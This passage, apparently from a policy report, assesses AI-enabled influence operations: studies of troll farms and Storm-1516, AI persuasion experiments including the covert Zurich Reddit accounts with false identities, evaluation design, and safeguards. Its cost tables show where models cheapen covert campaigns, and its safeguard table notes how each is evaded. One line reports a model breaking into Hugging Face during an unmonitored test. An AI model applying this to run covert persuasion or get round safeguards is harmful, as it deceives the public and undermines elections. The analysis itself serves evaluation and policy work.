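At the upper end of that interval, 0.78% of Twitter users would have switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump. Twitter users were about a fifth of American adults. If they were as likely to vote as anyone else, the switches would have moved the national gap by about 0.33 points, since each one takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. That is less than half of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, and Clinton would have needed to win other states too.

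The evidence sets looser limits on how much opinions could have changed. For 17 of 18 outcomes, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 30, 0.2 standard deviations would be 6 points, nearly as much as a 200-word message from a model shifted answers in the laboratory. The estimates were much closer to zero, at about 0.05 standard deviations.

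The study is observational, so other differences between heavily and lightly exposed users could have hidden an effect or created a false one. Its estimates also depend mostly on strong Republicans, who could not have moved much further towards Trump. They are much less informative about the Black users whom pages such as "Blacktivist" targeted. The study does not cover Facebook, Instagram, or the hacking and leaking of Democrats' emails.

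Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, and so give them a reason to distrust the election. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) similarly warns that exaggerated fear of foreign propaganda can damage trust in institutions as much as the propaganda does. A government could therefore help the people running small networks of fake accounts by publicly calling every such network a threat to democracy.

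### Changing what people talk about

An operation can also succeed without changing anyone's opinion. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Paths to Influence*, argue that troll farms choose their tactics to suit their goals, and one possible goal is to make an idea more prominent. Communication researchers call this agenda setting. Media coverage affects which issues people consider important and which aspects of them they discuss.

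*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) measured whether Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the fake Talarico video, had managed this. The study followed 11 false stories the group released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each claimed that Volodymyr Zelensky or his wife had bought luxuries such as yachts, a French vineyard or a Bugatti.

The stories were easy to trace because they contained words that hardly anyone had used in connection with Zelensky. For each story, the researchers calculated the weekly share of X posts mentioning Zelensky that also contained a keyword such as "Cartier", from four weeks before the story's release to four weeks after. They made a similar calculation with Google's data on worldwide searches.

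A post with the word "Cartier" might be mocking the story, so Warren and colleagues also had a language model sort 40,000 random posts about Zelensky by whether they accused him of corruption, debunked such accusations or did neither.

The first row of the table shows the average before a story appeared. The other rows show the change from that average in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

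| Week | X posts with the story's keywords | X posts alleging corruption | Google searches with the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before release | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| First week | +7.6* | +6.8* | +5.3* |
| Second week | +0.9* | −0.6 | +2.5* |
| Third week | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8* |
| Fourth week | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Fifth week | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

X users posted about Zelensky roughly 75,000 times a day on average, so 7.6% of a typical week's posts would be about 40,000. The share of posts alleging corruption rose by almost as much as the share with the keywords. This suggests that the stories added to the accusations against Zelensky rather than just replacing older ones.

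Each story's effect on X mostly faded within a week. Storm-1516 compensated by releasing more stories, and Warren and colleagues calculate that the 11 stories raised the share of posts alleging corruption by about a tenth over the full 18 months. News organisations debunked nearly every story, often quickly, but posts debunking the accusations made up only 0.3% of the discussion.

The rise in keywords is convincing evidence, since it is hard to think of another reason why people would suddenly connect Zelensky with Cartier. The corruption figures are less convincing because the operators might have released stories when corruption was already in the news, and because the language model missed about four in ten of the posts that human readers classed as accusations.

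Fake accounts could also have inflated the numbers on X. But the results were similar or stronger when Warren and colleagues removed the 20% of users with the fewest followers, and the Google searches suggest that real people were curious. Some may have searched because they doubted the story.

Talk of this kind could affect policy by influencing politicians. Warren and colleagues cite research on Twitter which found that legislators are more likely to follow the public's choice of topics than to lead it, and that they respond most to their own supporters. A member of Congress who sees supporters complaining about Zelensky's yachts may conclude that their supporters oppose aid to Ukraine, even if most have never thought about it. Linvill says in the interview with Jackson and Hendrix that changing the conversation can sometimes be just as powerful as changing someone's mind.

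Some politicians repeated the stories. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the yacht story and said anyone who voted to fund Ukraine was funding corruption. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance repeated one while he was a senator. Both already opposed aid to Ukraine, so the stories may have given them an argument without changing their position. Nobody has shown that Storm-1516 changed the outcome of a vote in Congress.

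Warren and colleagues also use agenda setting to question studies like the one by Eady and colleagues, which compare people who saw an operation's posts with people who did not. If everyone eventually hears a story from a friend or a politician, the two groups will look the same even if the story has changed many minds in both. This criticism is fair, but it could be used to dismiss any null result. Researchers would need to measure the indirect effects to show that they are large, for instance by surveying the public before and after a story spreads.

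### The case that laboratory persuasion stays in the laboratory

Three essays from autumn 2026 argue that experiments on AI persuasion provide little evidence about its real-world effects. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still.

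*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 midterms that had chatbots exchange text messages with voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay that long. If one in twenty of the 1,700 conversations won a vote, the campaign would gain 85 votes. Those who stayed may have had much longer conversations than the 14 minutes typical of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, though an hour of texting can include long pauses.

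During an election, unlike in the experiments, voters also hear from rival campaigns, journalists and relatives, often on the same day. The Ohio canvassing is better evidence that this competition matters than anything in the three essays, because the same organisation had an effect in August and none in the autumn.

Tadepalli also argues that participants treat the AI as a trusted source by default, but wouldn't trust an unknown social media account. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a related experiment in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine.

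If this also holds in politics, an operator who passes a chatbot off as a farmer loses some of the chatbot's advantage. But exercise times are not a contentious subject, and Chen and colleagues found no such difference in conversations about immigration.

Tadepalli's argument from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of this. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point advertising effect. The argument also covers only advertisements, while the laboratory results that worry people most come from conversations.

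In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) puts the persuasive ability of current AIs somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional. This is lower than the experiments in which models beat champion debaters would suggest, partly because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include attracting attention and building relationships. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the limited experimental evidence.

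### Replies to the sceptics

The low reply rate matters less if people start the conversation themselves, for instance by asking a chatbot about a story propagandists have planted. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers.

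The researchers chose topics where they expected to find the problem, and few people may ask about topics with no news coverage. A chatbot that repeats a claim in passing also behaves differently from the models in the persuasion experiments. Even the chatbot that Velez and colleagues told to argue covertly had no detectable effect.

Linch's essay also contains some evidence against its conclusion. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and the accounts were better at changing people's minds than about 98% of users. Some used false identities, including one that posed as a rape victim. Users could have scrolled past the replies, but the model still did better than when OpenAI had graders rate its replies. However, ChangeMyView users have asked to hear opposing arguments, which very few voters do.

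Small effects can also decide close elections if an operation reaches enough people. In an election with a million voters and Wisconsin's margin of 0.77 points, the losing side would need to convert about 3,850 of its opponent's voters. The table uses Kalla and Broockman's estimates to show how many people it would have to contact.

| Effect of one contact | Contacts needed |
|---|---|
| One vote per 800 contacts (general election, best guess) | 3.1 million |
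| One vote per 175 contacts (general election, optimistic) | 670,000 |
| 3.2 votes per 100 contacts (ballot measure) | 120,000 |

The first figure is three times the electorate. The last is an eighth of the electorate, which an ordinary campaign could contact, but a covert operation would have trouble contacting that many voters without someone noticing.

Covert effects are also hard to measure. If the texting campaign gains 85 votes per 100,000 people contacted, its effect on the whole group is 0.085 percentage points. To detect that reliably in an evenly divided electorate, researchers would need to compare more than five million people who received a text with as many who didn't. The lack of visible effects in election results is therefore weak evidence that chatbots persuade nobody, though it is better evidence that they did not change millions of votes.

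The sceptics' evidence also covers only what people have done with AI so far. Campaigns and governments may take years to learn how to use a new tool, and most of the known operations did not use models for long conversations with voters. Their small audiences are therefore a poor guide to what a more ambitious operator could do. These limits mean that the evidence cannot rule out a high risk, but they are not a reason to think the risk is high.

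### What would prove each side wrong

The two sides could settle much of this dispute with the method Kalla and Broockman used on doorsteps. A campaign would have a chatbot text voters shortly before a general election. The chatbot would argue for a candidate with half of those who reply and talk about something else with the other half. If one conversation in twenty wins a vote, detecting the effect would take about 3,100 people who reply and later report how they voted. At a reply rate of 1.7%, that means texting roughly 180,000 people, which a large campaign could afford.

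The sceptics would be wrong about persuasion if, on election day, the vote of the group that heard the argument still differed by several percentage points from that of a group that didn't, despite what the other side had told them in the meantime. They would be wrong about attention if reply rates rose to 10% or 20%, or if large numbers of people began to ask chatbots how to vote and followed the answers.

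People who expect large effects would be wrong if several such experiments found almost nothing in both general elections and ballot measures. If they claim that operators will use AI more effectively later, they should also say by when. If capable models remain cheap through the 2028 US presidential election, and investigators with access to platform data still find only operations with tiny audiences, it will be much harder to argue that operators just need more time.

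The claim about agenda setting needs a different test. Warren and colleagues have shown that Storm-1516 can get people to talk about a story. They would be wrong about why this matters if voters surveyed after each new story cared no more about Ukrainian corruption than before, and if politicians spoke and voted as they did in weeks without one.

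## What evidence would show that a model has crossed the threshold?

The statement that a model can run sophisticated influence operations at low cost combines several claims, and no single study can test them all. Google's threshold also requires severe harm. A developer would need evidence for each claim in this table to support the whole argument.

| Claim | Suitable study | What a positive result would establish | What it would leave open |
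|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do each stage | Separate tests of planning, writing, keeping up personas and replying, with experienced staff as a comparison | Which jobs an operator could hand over | Whether the model can combine them |
| It can join the stages with little human help | A simulated campaign lasting weeks, with a log of the hours people spend on it | How much supervision the model needs | Whether the accounts would survive on a real platform |
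| The operation costs less than the best alternative | A trial in which some teams use the model and others use the best existing tools | How much time and money the model saves | Whether the cheaper operation has any effect |
| The output gets past platform defences and reaches people | A test on a closed network, with investigators looking for the accounts | How long the accounts last and who sees their posts | Whether they would last against better defences |
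| The people it reaches change | A randomised experiment with consenting participants and a later follow-up | How far beliefs or behaviour move | Whether an operation could get the same attention from the public |
| The change causes large harm | A calculation that combines reach, effect and, for example, the closeness of elections | How likely the operation is to alter an outcome | How bad that outcome would be |

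The last two claims matter only for severe harm. If an operation aims to distract people, researchers would need to measure attention instead of beliefs.

Multiplying the best results for each claim from different studies is risky, because people who agree to a conversation differ from people who merely see a post. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring exposure and persuasion on the same platform. Before their main experiment on universal basic income, they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. The chatbot could therefore persuade people when the subject came up, which suggests that its hidden arguments about basic income had little effect largely because basic income rarely came up.

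An estimate of harm can start with the share of votes an operation would change. If it reaches 5% of voters and gets 2% of those to switch sides, it changes 0.1% of all votes and moves the gap between two candidates by 0.2 percentage points. Analysts could then count how many past elections were closer than that. Google DeepMind calls its harm estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. For elections, there is at least plenty of data on how close the results usually are.

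### Costing an operation stage by stage

Google's method for assessing AI-enabled cyberattacks is a good model for testing the claim about cost. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) present it in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* and argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack much cheaper.

The researchers selected thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Ten Google security experts estimated what it would cost a colleague of median skill to repeat each phase without AI, giving ranges for the days of work and for other expenses. A second expert commented on each case or estimated it separately. The researchers converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least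 10% of the total cost.

Weaponization, which means preparing the malicious software, was the most common bottleneck, occurring in nine of the thirteen attacks at an average cost of about $207,000. Tests of a model should concentrate on expensive phases like this, because automating a phase that accounts for 2% of the cost can save at most 2%. Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges based on the bottlenecks, and it solved 11.

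To apply this to influence operations, researchers would choose well-documented cases, such as the Internet Research Agency and Storm-1516. Former platform investigators and people who have run advertising campaigns would estimate the cost of each stage of the operation without AI. Researchers would then test how much of the staff's work a model can do at each stage and add up the remaining costs.

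The table uses invented figures to show what the result might look like for a six-month campaign against a dam. A day of work costs $100, and the table leaves out the price of the model, which would be small.

| Stage | Staff days | Other costs | Cost without a model | Staff work the model takes over | Cost with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing aims and audiences | 60 | $0 | $6,000 | 50% | $3,000 |
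| Making content | 600 | $0 | $60,000 | 90% | $6,000 |
| Creating personas and accounts | 150 | $15,000 | $30,000 | 60% | $21,000 |
| Distributing | 100 | $30,000 | $40,000 | 50% | $35,000 |
| Replying to people | 500 | $0 | $50,000 | 90% | $5,000 |
| Measuring results | 40 | $10,000 | $14,000 | 50% | $12,000 |
| Total | 1,450 | $55,000 | $200,000 | 81% | $82,000 |

In this example, the model does 81% of the work but cuts costs by 59%. Writing and replying were the largest costs without the model. With it, accounts and distribution make up about two-thirds of the budget, so a model that writes better would save almost no more money. Even a model that did all the staff's work would leave $55,000 in other costs. People still do 19% of the work, which would exceed Anthropic's limit of 10% human oversight if that limit refers to hours.

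The saving depends on what the new model is compared with. If an operator could already run the campaign for $95,000 with a free open-weight model, the new model would save only another $13,000, or 14%. Compared with a world without generative AI, which is Google's baseline, it would save 59%.

The method has two weaknesses when applied to influence operations. Rodriguez and colleagues could choose attacks by the damage they did, but nobody has established which influence operations did the most damage. Researchers would have to choose cases by reach or complexity instead. Success is also easier to check in a cyber test, where the model has to find a hidden piece of text. A model can always produce 1,000 comments, so a test of an influence operation needs a minimum standard, such as readers finding them as believable as comments by experienced staff.

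A few unusual cases can also distort the averages. In the cyber study, the attackers' final actions cost an average of $525,000 in the cases where they were a bottleneck, but excluding SolarWinds lowers that average to $16,500. Estimates based on the Internet Research Agency, which had hundreds of employees, could mislead in the same way.

### What "no significant uplift" can mean

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro showed "no significant uplift versus prior models" in manipulation. A result like this can mean that the models are about equally persuasive, or that the study was too small to detect a difference.

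A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose people rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is an assumption. To detect a 2-point difference between two models, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 2² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

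With only 200 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the real difference were about 5.6 points, but about a 17% chance if it were 2 points.

In the Gemini 3 Pro test, 421 people talked to a chatbot. If Google split them evenly between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 210 talked to each model. Google compared the odds of outcomes such as signing a petition, rather than average ratings. With 210 people per model and rates near 50%, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more, such as 43% against 57%. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore have been noticeably more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro without the test detecting it.

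Small improvements can also add up unnoticed. If each new model is 2 points more persuasive than the last, a developer that tests 200 people per model will usually find no significant difference between one model and the next, but after five releases the total increase is 10 points. Comparing every model with the same baseline, as Google does with its flashcards, helps prevent this if the developer also publishes the size of the effect.

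Before the test, a developer should state the smallest difference that would matter. If the whole confidence interval lies below that value, the developer can conclude that the uplift is too small to matter. If two models are equally persuasive, a study with 1,570 people per group has an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point advantage for the new model.

A study needs fewer people if it adjusts for their initial opinions. If opinions before and after the conversation correlate at 0.8, about 565 people per group are enough. Hackenburg and colleagues made this adjustment and had roughly 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders. They estimated the models' lead over each group to within about 1.5 points.

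Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations on their combined measure of support for basic income, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. They called this statistically significant, using a one-sided test. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the top of the interval would be only 1.4 points. A result like this is more reassuring than a non-significant one from a small study, because it rules out a large average effect under the same conditions.

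### The Zurich experiment

The most realistic way to test whether AI accounts can persuade people is to run them on a real platform. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich did this on Reddit's ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025, without telling users or moderators. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

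The summary *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how the team posted AI-written replies on a forum where users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Models wrote 16 possible replies to a post, another model chose the best, and a researcher checked it before it went online. For some replies, a model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. These personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, general replies 17%, replies from a model trained on earlier successful comments 9%, and human comments 3%.

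The comparison with humans is weak. The team randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI reply, but the human comments came from whoever happened to write one, including people who put in little effort. The team also excluded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. The experiment is better evidence that AI comments can pass as human, since no user voiced a suspicion that an AI had written them. But a researcher reviewed every comment, so the experiment does not show that the accounts could run without supervision.

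Much of the anger was about the false identities. Besides the supposed rape victim, they included a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity for their author, such as a profession or a personal experience.

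The team informed the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment ended. The moderators told the forum in late April and also complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers first argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, then apologised and decided not to publish.

The university's ethics committee had seen the plan a year earlier and called it "exceptionally challenging", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. It recommended telling participants as much as possible and following Reddit's rules. However, the committee's decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The moderators said the lead researcher received a formal warning.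 The university said this person had left before the experiment began and that the researchers were responsible for the experiment. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

Researchers may sometimes study people without their consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says this is acceptable if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. Afterwards, the researchers must explain what they did and let people withdraw their data. They also need permission from those responsible for the community, who on Reddit are the moderators. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably made the Zurich experiment too risky.

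A covert test of a whole influence operation would meet these conditions less well. Researchers could not explain the test afterwards to everyone who had seen a post or heard its claims from a friend. If the test changed the result of a real election, it would cause the harm the researchers wanted to prevent.

### Tests that don't deceive the public

Researchers can hide part of an experiment from consenting participants. Velez and colleagues, for example, did not tell participants which opinion the chatbot was promoting. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone in the groups where the model argued for conspiracies received corrections before leaving. This approach works for measuring persuasion, but people who know they are in a study may be more attentive or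 suspicious than usual. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers also can't cause serious harm to find out whether a model could.

Researchers could use a closed social network to test several accounts working together. Volunteers would know that some accounts might be fake, but not which ones. Because the volunteers would talk to one another, researchers should randomly assign whole communities, not individuals, to networks with or without the operation. Assigning whole communities reduces the study's statistical power. If the study had 20 communities of 100 people, and opinions within a community had a correlation of 0.02, the 2,000 volunteers would provide about as much information as 670 unconnected people.

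A test on a closed network can show how well investigators spot the accounts, but it can't reproduce the competition for attention on a large platform. Its results will also go out of date as defences improve. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit refined its automated detection after the Zurich experiment. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit was removing nearly 2 million fake votes a day by July 2026.

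Trials of operators would provide the best evidence on cost. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it considered early results from a comparable biology trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who could use language models for laboratory work with novices who had only the internet. A trial for influence operations could give teams of marketing or campaign staff the same goal on a closed network. Some teams would work without AI, some with the best open-weight model and some with the new model. Researchers would record each team's hours, spending and results.

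This trial could be fairly small because the savings might be large. If the standard deviation of hours between teams is 30% of the average, 20 teams per group are enough to detect a saving of about 27%. The same 60 teams would be far too few to detect a 2-point difference in persuasion. But ordinary marketing staff may lack the skills of professional propagandists, so researchers should include some people who have investigated or imitated covert operations.

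Incident data can show whether the tests resemble what operators do. Rodriguez and colleagues examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks when choosing which kinds of attack to test. A comparable collection for influence operations could record which stages of a campaign a model handled, how many people worked on it and how long the accounts survived. It would have the same gaps as the cases AI companies have published.

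### Simulated participants

Some researchers replace people with language models, as Anthropic does in its campaign test. This avoids the ethical problem and costs much less. It is a reasonable way to test whether a model can manage accounts, stay on schedule and respond to setbacks, but it gives much weaker evidence of what real people would believe.

When Akbulut and colleagues compared simulated participants with real people, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with the simulated participants, probably because they behaved differently. A developer that relied only on simulations would have overestimated how often the model uses such tactics with people.

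Simulated social networks have similar problems. Tangermann (2025), in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*, describes one in which GPT-4o played every user. The researchers, Petter Törnberg and Maik Larooij, tried six ways of making it less polarised, and none worked well. Törnberg acknowledged that using AI to imitate people brings biases and limitations. The simulation alone can't show whether the attempts failed because of how social networks work or because of how GPT-4o behaves.

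Adding more simulated participants does not correct a bias in the model that generates them. A study with 10,000 of them may have excellent statistical power, but they all come from one model or a few similar ones. If they are persuaded too easily and the estimated average effect is 4 points too high, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but will not remove the 4-point error.

Developers could check a simulation against past experiments with people. The simulated results should match the real ones in the size of the effects and in which persuaders did best. The experiments should be newer than the simulating model's training data, which might otherwise include the results. Developers would also need to repeat the check for each new persuader, because a simulation that predicts how people respond to one model may not predict how they respond to another.

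## Should persuasion have a capability threshold at all?

OpenAI and its critics agree that an AI company should look for influence operations among its users. They disagree about whether it should also test a model's persuasiveness before release and commit in advance to extra safeguards if the model scores high. OpenAI dropped that commitment in April 2025, and Google made one in September 2025.

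### Reactions to OpenAI's decision

The next day, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported responses from outside the company in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, an article for Fortune magazine. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that persuasion can be far more dangerous for some people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously disagreed and thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with propaganda. The researcher argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

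Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks just as their models approach them. The timing fits that worry, since Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's recent models had already reached the medium level for persuasion, and the old rules barred the company from releasing a model at the next level, high. But the new rules let OpenAI release a model rated high in a category if its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI could therefore have kept persuasion in the framework without giving up any releases. It would have had to publish its test results and, for a model rated high, write a report on how well the safeguards work.

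In September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, which obliged the company to strengthen the model's safeguards. No finding about Astra's persuasiveness could have required this. Even so, inclusion in the framework guarantees less than it seems to. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* prefers the new structure to the old one but criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

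The most detailed criticism comes from the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem, and that a developer can reasonably leave out harms that people can repair after they begin. But Mowshowitz doubts that any social response would work against a model at OpenAI's old critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. People might not try to undo the harm, because the model would have persuaded them not to.

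Current evidence gives little support to the idea that the effects of AI persuasion become entrenched. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the models' effect had disappeared five to ten months later, though Mowshowitz is describing much more capable models. Mowshowitz's stronger argument is that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. OpenAI stopped testing persuasion for its framework shortly before outside researchers found that models could beat champion debaters. Continued testing could have shown the change coming.

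### Is monitoring enough?

OpenAI now argues that many manipulation risks are best handled by system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing beforehand. Evidence from real operations supports part of this argument. How far a story spread depended heavily on the accounts, influencers and editors that carried it, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

However, a company also needs tests to decide how closely to monitor each model. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI introduced monitoring for its most capable models, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing cost. No such monitoring was running on the model that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. The new system looks for misbehaviour by the model,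 not for propagandists, but in both cases a company has to know which models need close monitoring if it is expensive.

OpenAI's objection to testing before release is specific to manipulation. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions that would test models before release. Cost is unlikely to be the reason for the objection. Reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two models takes about 3,140 participants under the assumptions used earlier. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues calculated for Prolific, the study would cost roughly $7,500, plus the researchers' time.

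Deciding which score is dangerous is much harder, since nobody knows how much a 2-point gain in a paid conversation adds to the harm from a real operation. A developer could set a provisional threshold and revise it, as Google does. For other risks, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. Anthropic called its result for Mythos 5.1 on influence campaigns inconclusive, so under a rule like OpenAI's, that model might have counted as over the threshold.

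European law has settled part of the dispute. Goldman and Kahn report that in April 2025 some members of the European Parliament were worried that a draft of the EU Code of Practice made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. Signatories can argue about methods, but they can't replace the assessment with monitoring.

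### Explanation or manipulation?

Goldman and Kahn also mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. Other experiments have used models to promote conspiracies. Promoting a conspiracy theory and debunking one depend on much the same ability, so a model trained to be less convincing might become worse at explaining why a vaccine is safe.

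A threshold doesn't require developers to weaken their models, so this objection isn't a serious one. OpenAI points out in its framework that reducing a risk generally does not require reducing the capability. Biological and cybersecurity capabilities are also both useful and dangerous, and OpenAI has thresholds for them.

Persuasion also differs from domains such as chemical weapons in that a harmful request can be identical to a legitimate one. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but an environmental charity and the government behind the invented farmer could ask for the same paragraph about a dam and get the same accurate answer. No filter that reads only the paragraph can tell the two uses apart. A safeguard has to use information about who is asking and where the text ends up, which is a good argument for responding to a high score with monitoring.

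Developers could also make the threshold more selective by testing how well a model persuades people of things that are false or bad for them. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they compared right and wrong answers in their quiz. A model that explains well but struggles to convince people of falsehoods would then stay below the threshold. But such a test would miss operations like the farmer's, which deceive people only about who is speaking.

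### Does society have time to respond?

Google justifies moderate security by saying that harm builds up slowly and social defences are strong. It doesn't use these points to argue against having a threshold, and they would not be good reasons to go without one.

The effects of Storm-1516's false stories and of conversations with chatbots faded over time. But elections have deadlines, and the fake video of James Talarico spread while Texans were already voting. If such a video decided a close race, a correction a month later would not change the result.

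The social defences have a mixed record. News organisations debunked nearly all the stories about Zelensky, but very few posts on X did. The US government has also closed two offices that tracked foreign campaigns. OpenAI (2026) lists AI literacy and content provenance among its policy priorities, and both could help, but slowly.

The security level that Google recommends is also poorly suited to the people who run influence operations. Google recommends the same level for chemical and biological weapons, partly because the groups that would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be able to steal the model. That reasoning doesn't hold for manipulation, because governments run many of the best-known influence operations. Governments also have some of the most capable hackers, whom Google's measures at this level are not designed to stop.

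### What each safeguard covers

A threshold is only as useful as the safeguards it triggers. The table compares the main safeguards, most of which are already in use to some extent.

| Safeguard | What it can do | What gets past it | Does it work if the operator runs an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Stop people who openly ask for a deceptive campaign | Requests that look innocent one at a time | No, users can train the model to stop refusing |
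| Account bans by the developer | Interrupt an operation and help to expose it | Operators who open new accounts or change models | No |
| Usage rules for political campaigns | Deter campaigns that want to obey the rules | Covert operators | Hardly, since nobody can see the use |
| Checks on the developer's customers | Make large-scale use traceable to a person or company | Front companies and stolen identities | No |
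| Provenance labels | Show how someone made an image, recording or video | Most text, and files from which someone has removed the label | Only if the operator adds the label |
| Identity checks on social media | Make fake accounts more expensive | Stolen identities and real people who lend their accounts | Yes |

OpenAI's ban on political campaigning mostly deters those with a reputation to lose, such as a party that could be sued or embarrassed for having chatbots text voters. It is less likely to deter the Iranian operators behind the invented journalists, who had already lied to every editor they wrote to. The ban still helps against such operators, because OpenAI can close an account for political work without first proving that the content is false.

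Provenance labels are records attached to a file that show where it came from and how it was edited. OpenAI helps steer C2PA, an industry group that sets a standard for them, and has supported state legislation on provenance in Florida and California. Labels can help a photographer prove that a picture is real, but they do much less against a forger, who leaves the label off. Viewers can infer very little from a missing label until most genuine videos carry one, and a comment pasted into a social network usually has no label.

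Identity checks on platforms are the only safeguard in the table that works fully regardless of the model. They also make accounts more expensive, and accounts are the part of an operation that AI does least to make cheaper. In the invented six-month campaign against the dam, accounts and related services cost $15,000. If stricter checks tripled that price, the campaign's total cost would rise by 15% without a model, from $200,000 to $230,000, and by 37% with one, from $82,000 to $112,000. The checks can also harm other users. An Iranian dissident who posts under a false name may be in danger if a platform asks for a passport and then loses the data.

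### How long can a developer hold the capability back?

The first four safeguards in the table depend on the operator using a company's service. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or somebody steals them, the developer can't monitor people who run the model themselves. People who want a threshold can cite this as a reason to test early, because no one can recall public weights. But it also supports the objection that a single developer's caution may achieve little if a similar open-weight model will soon appear anyway.

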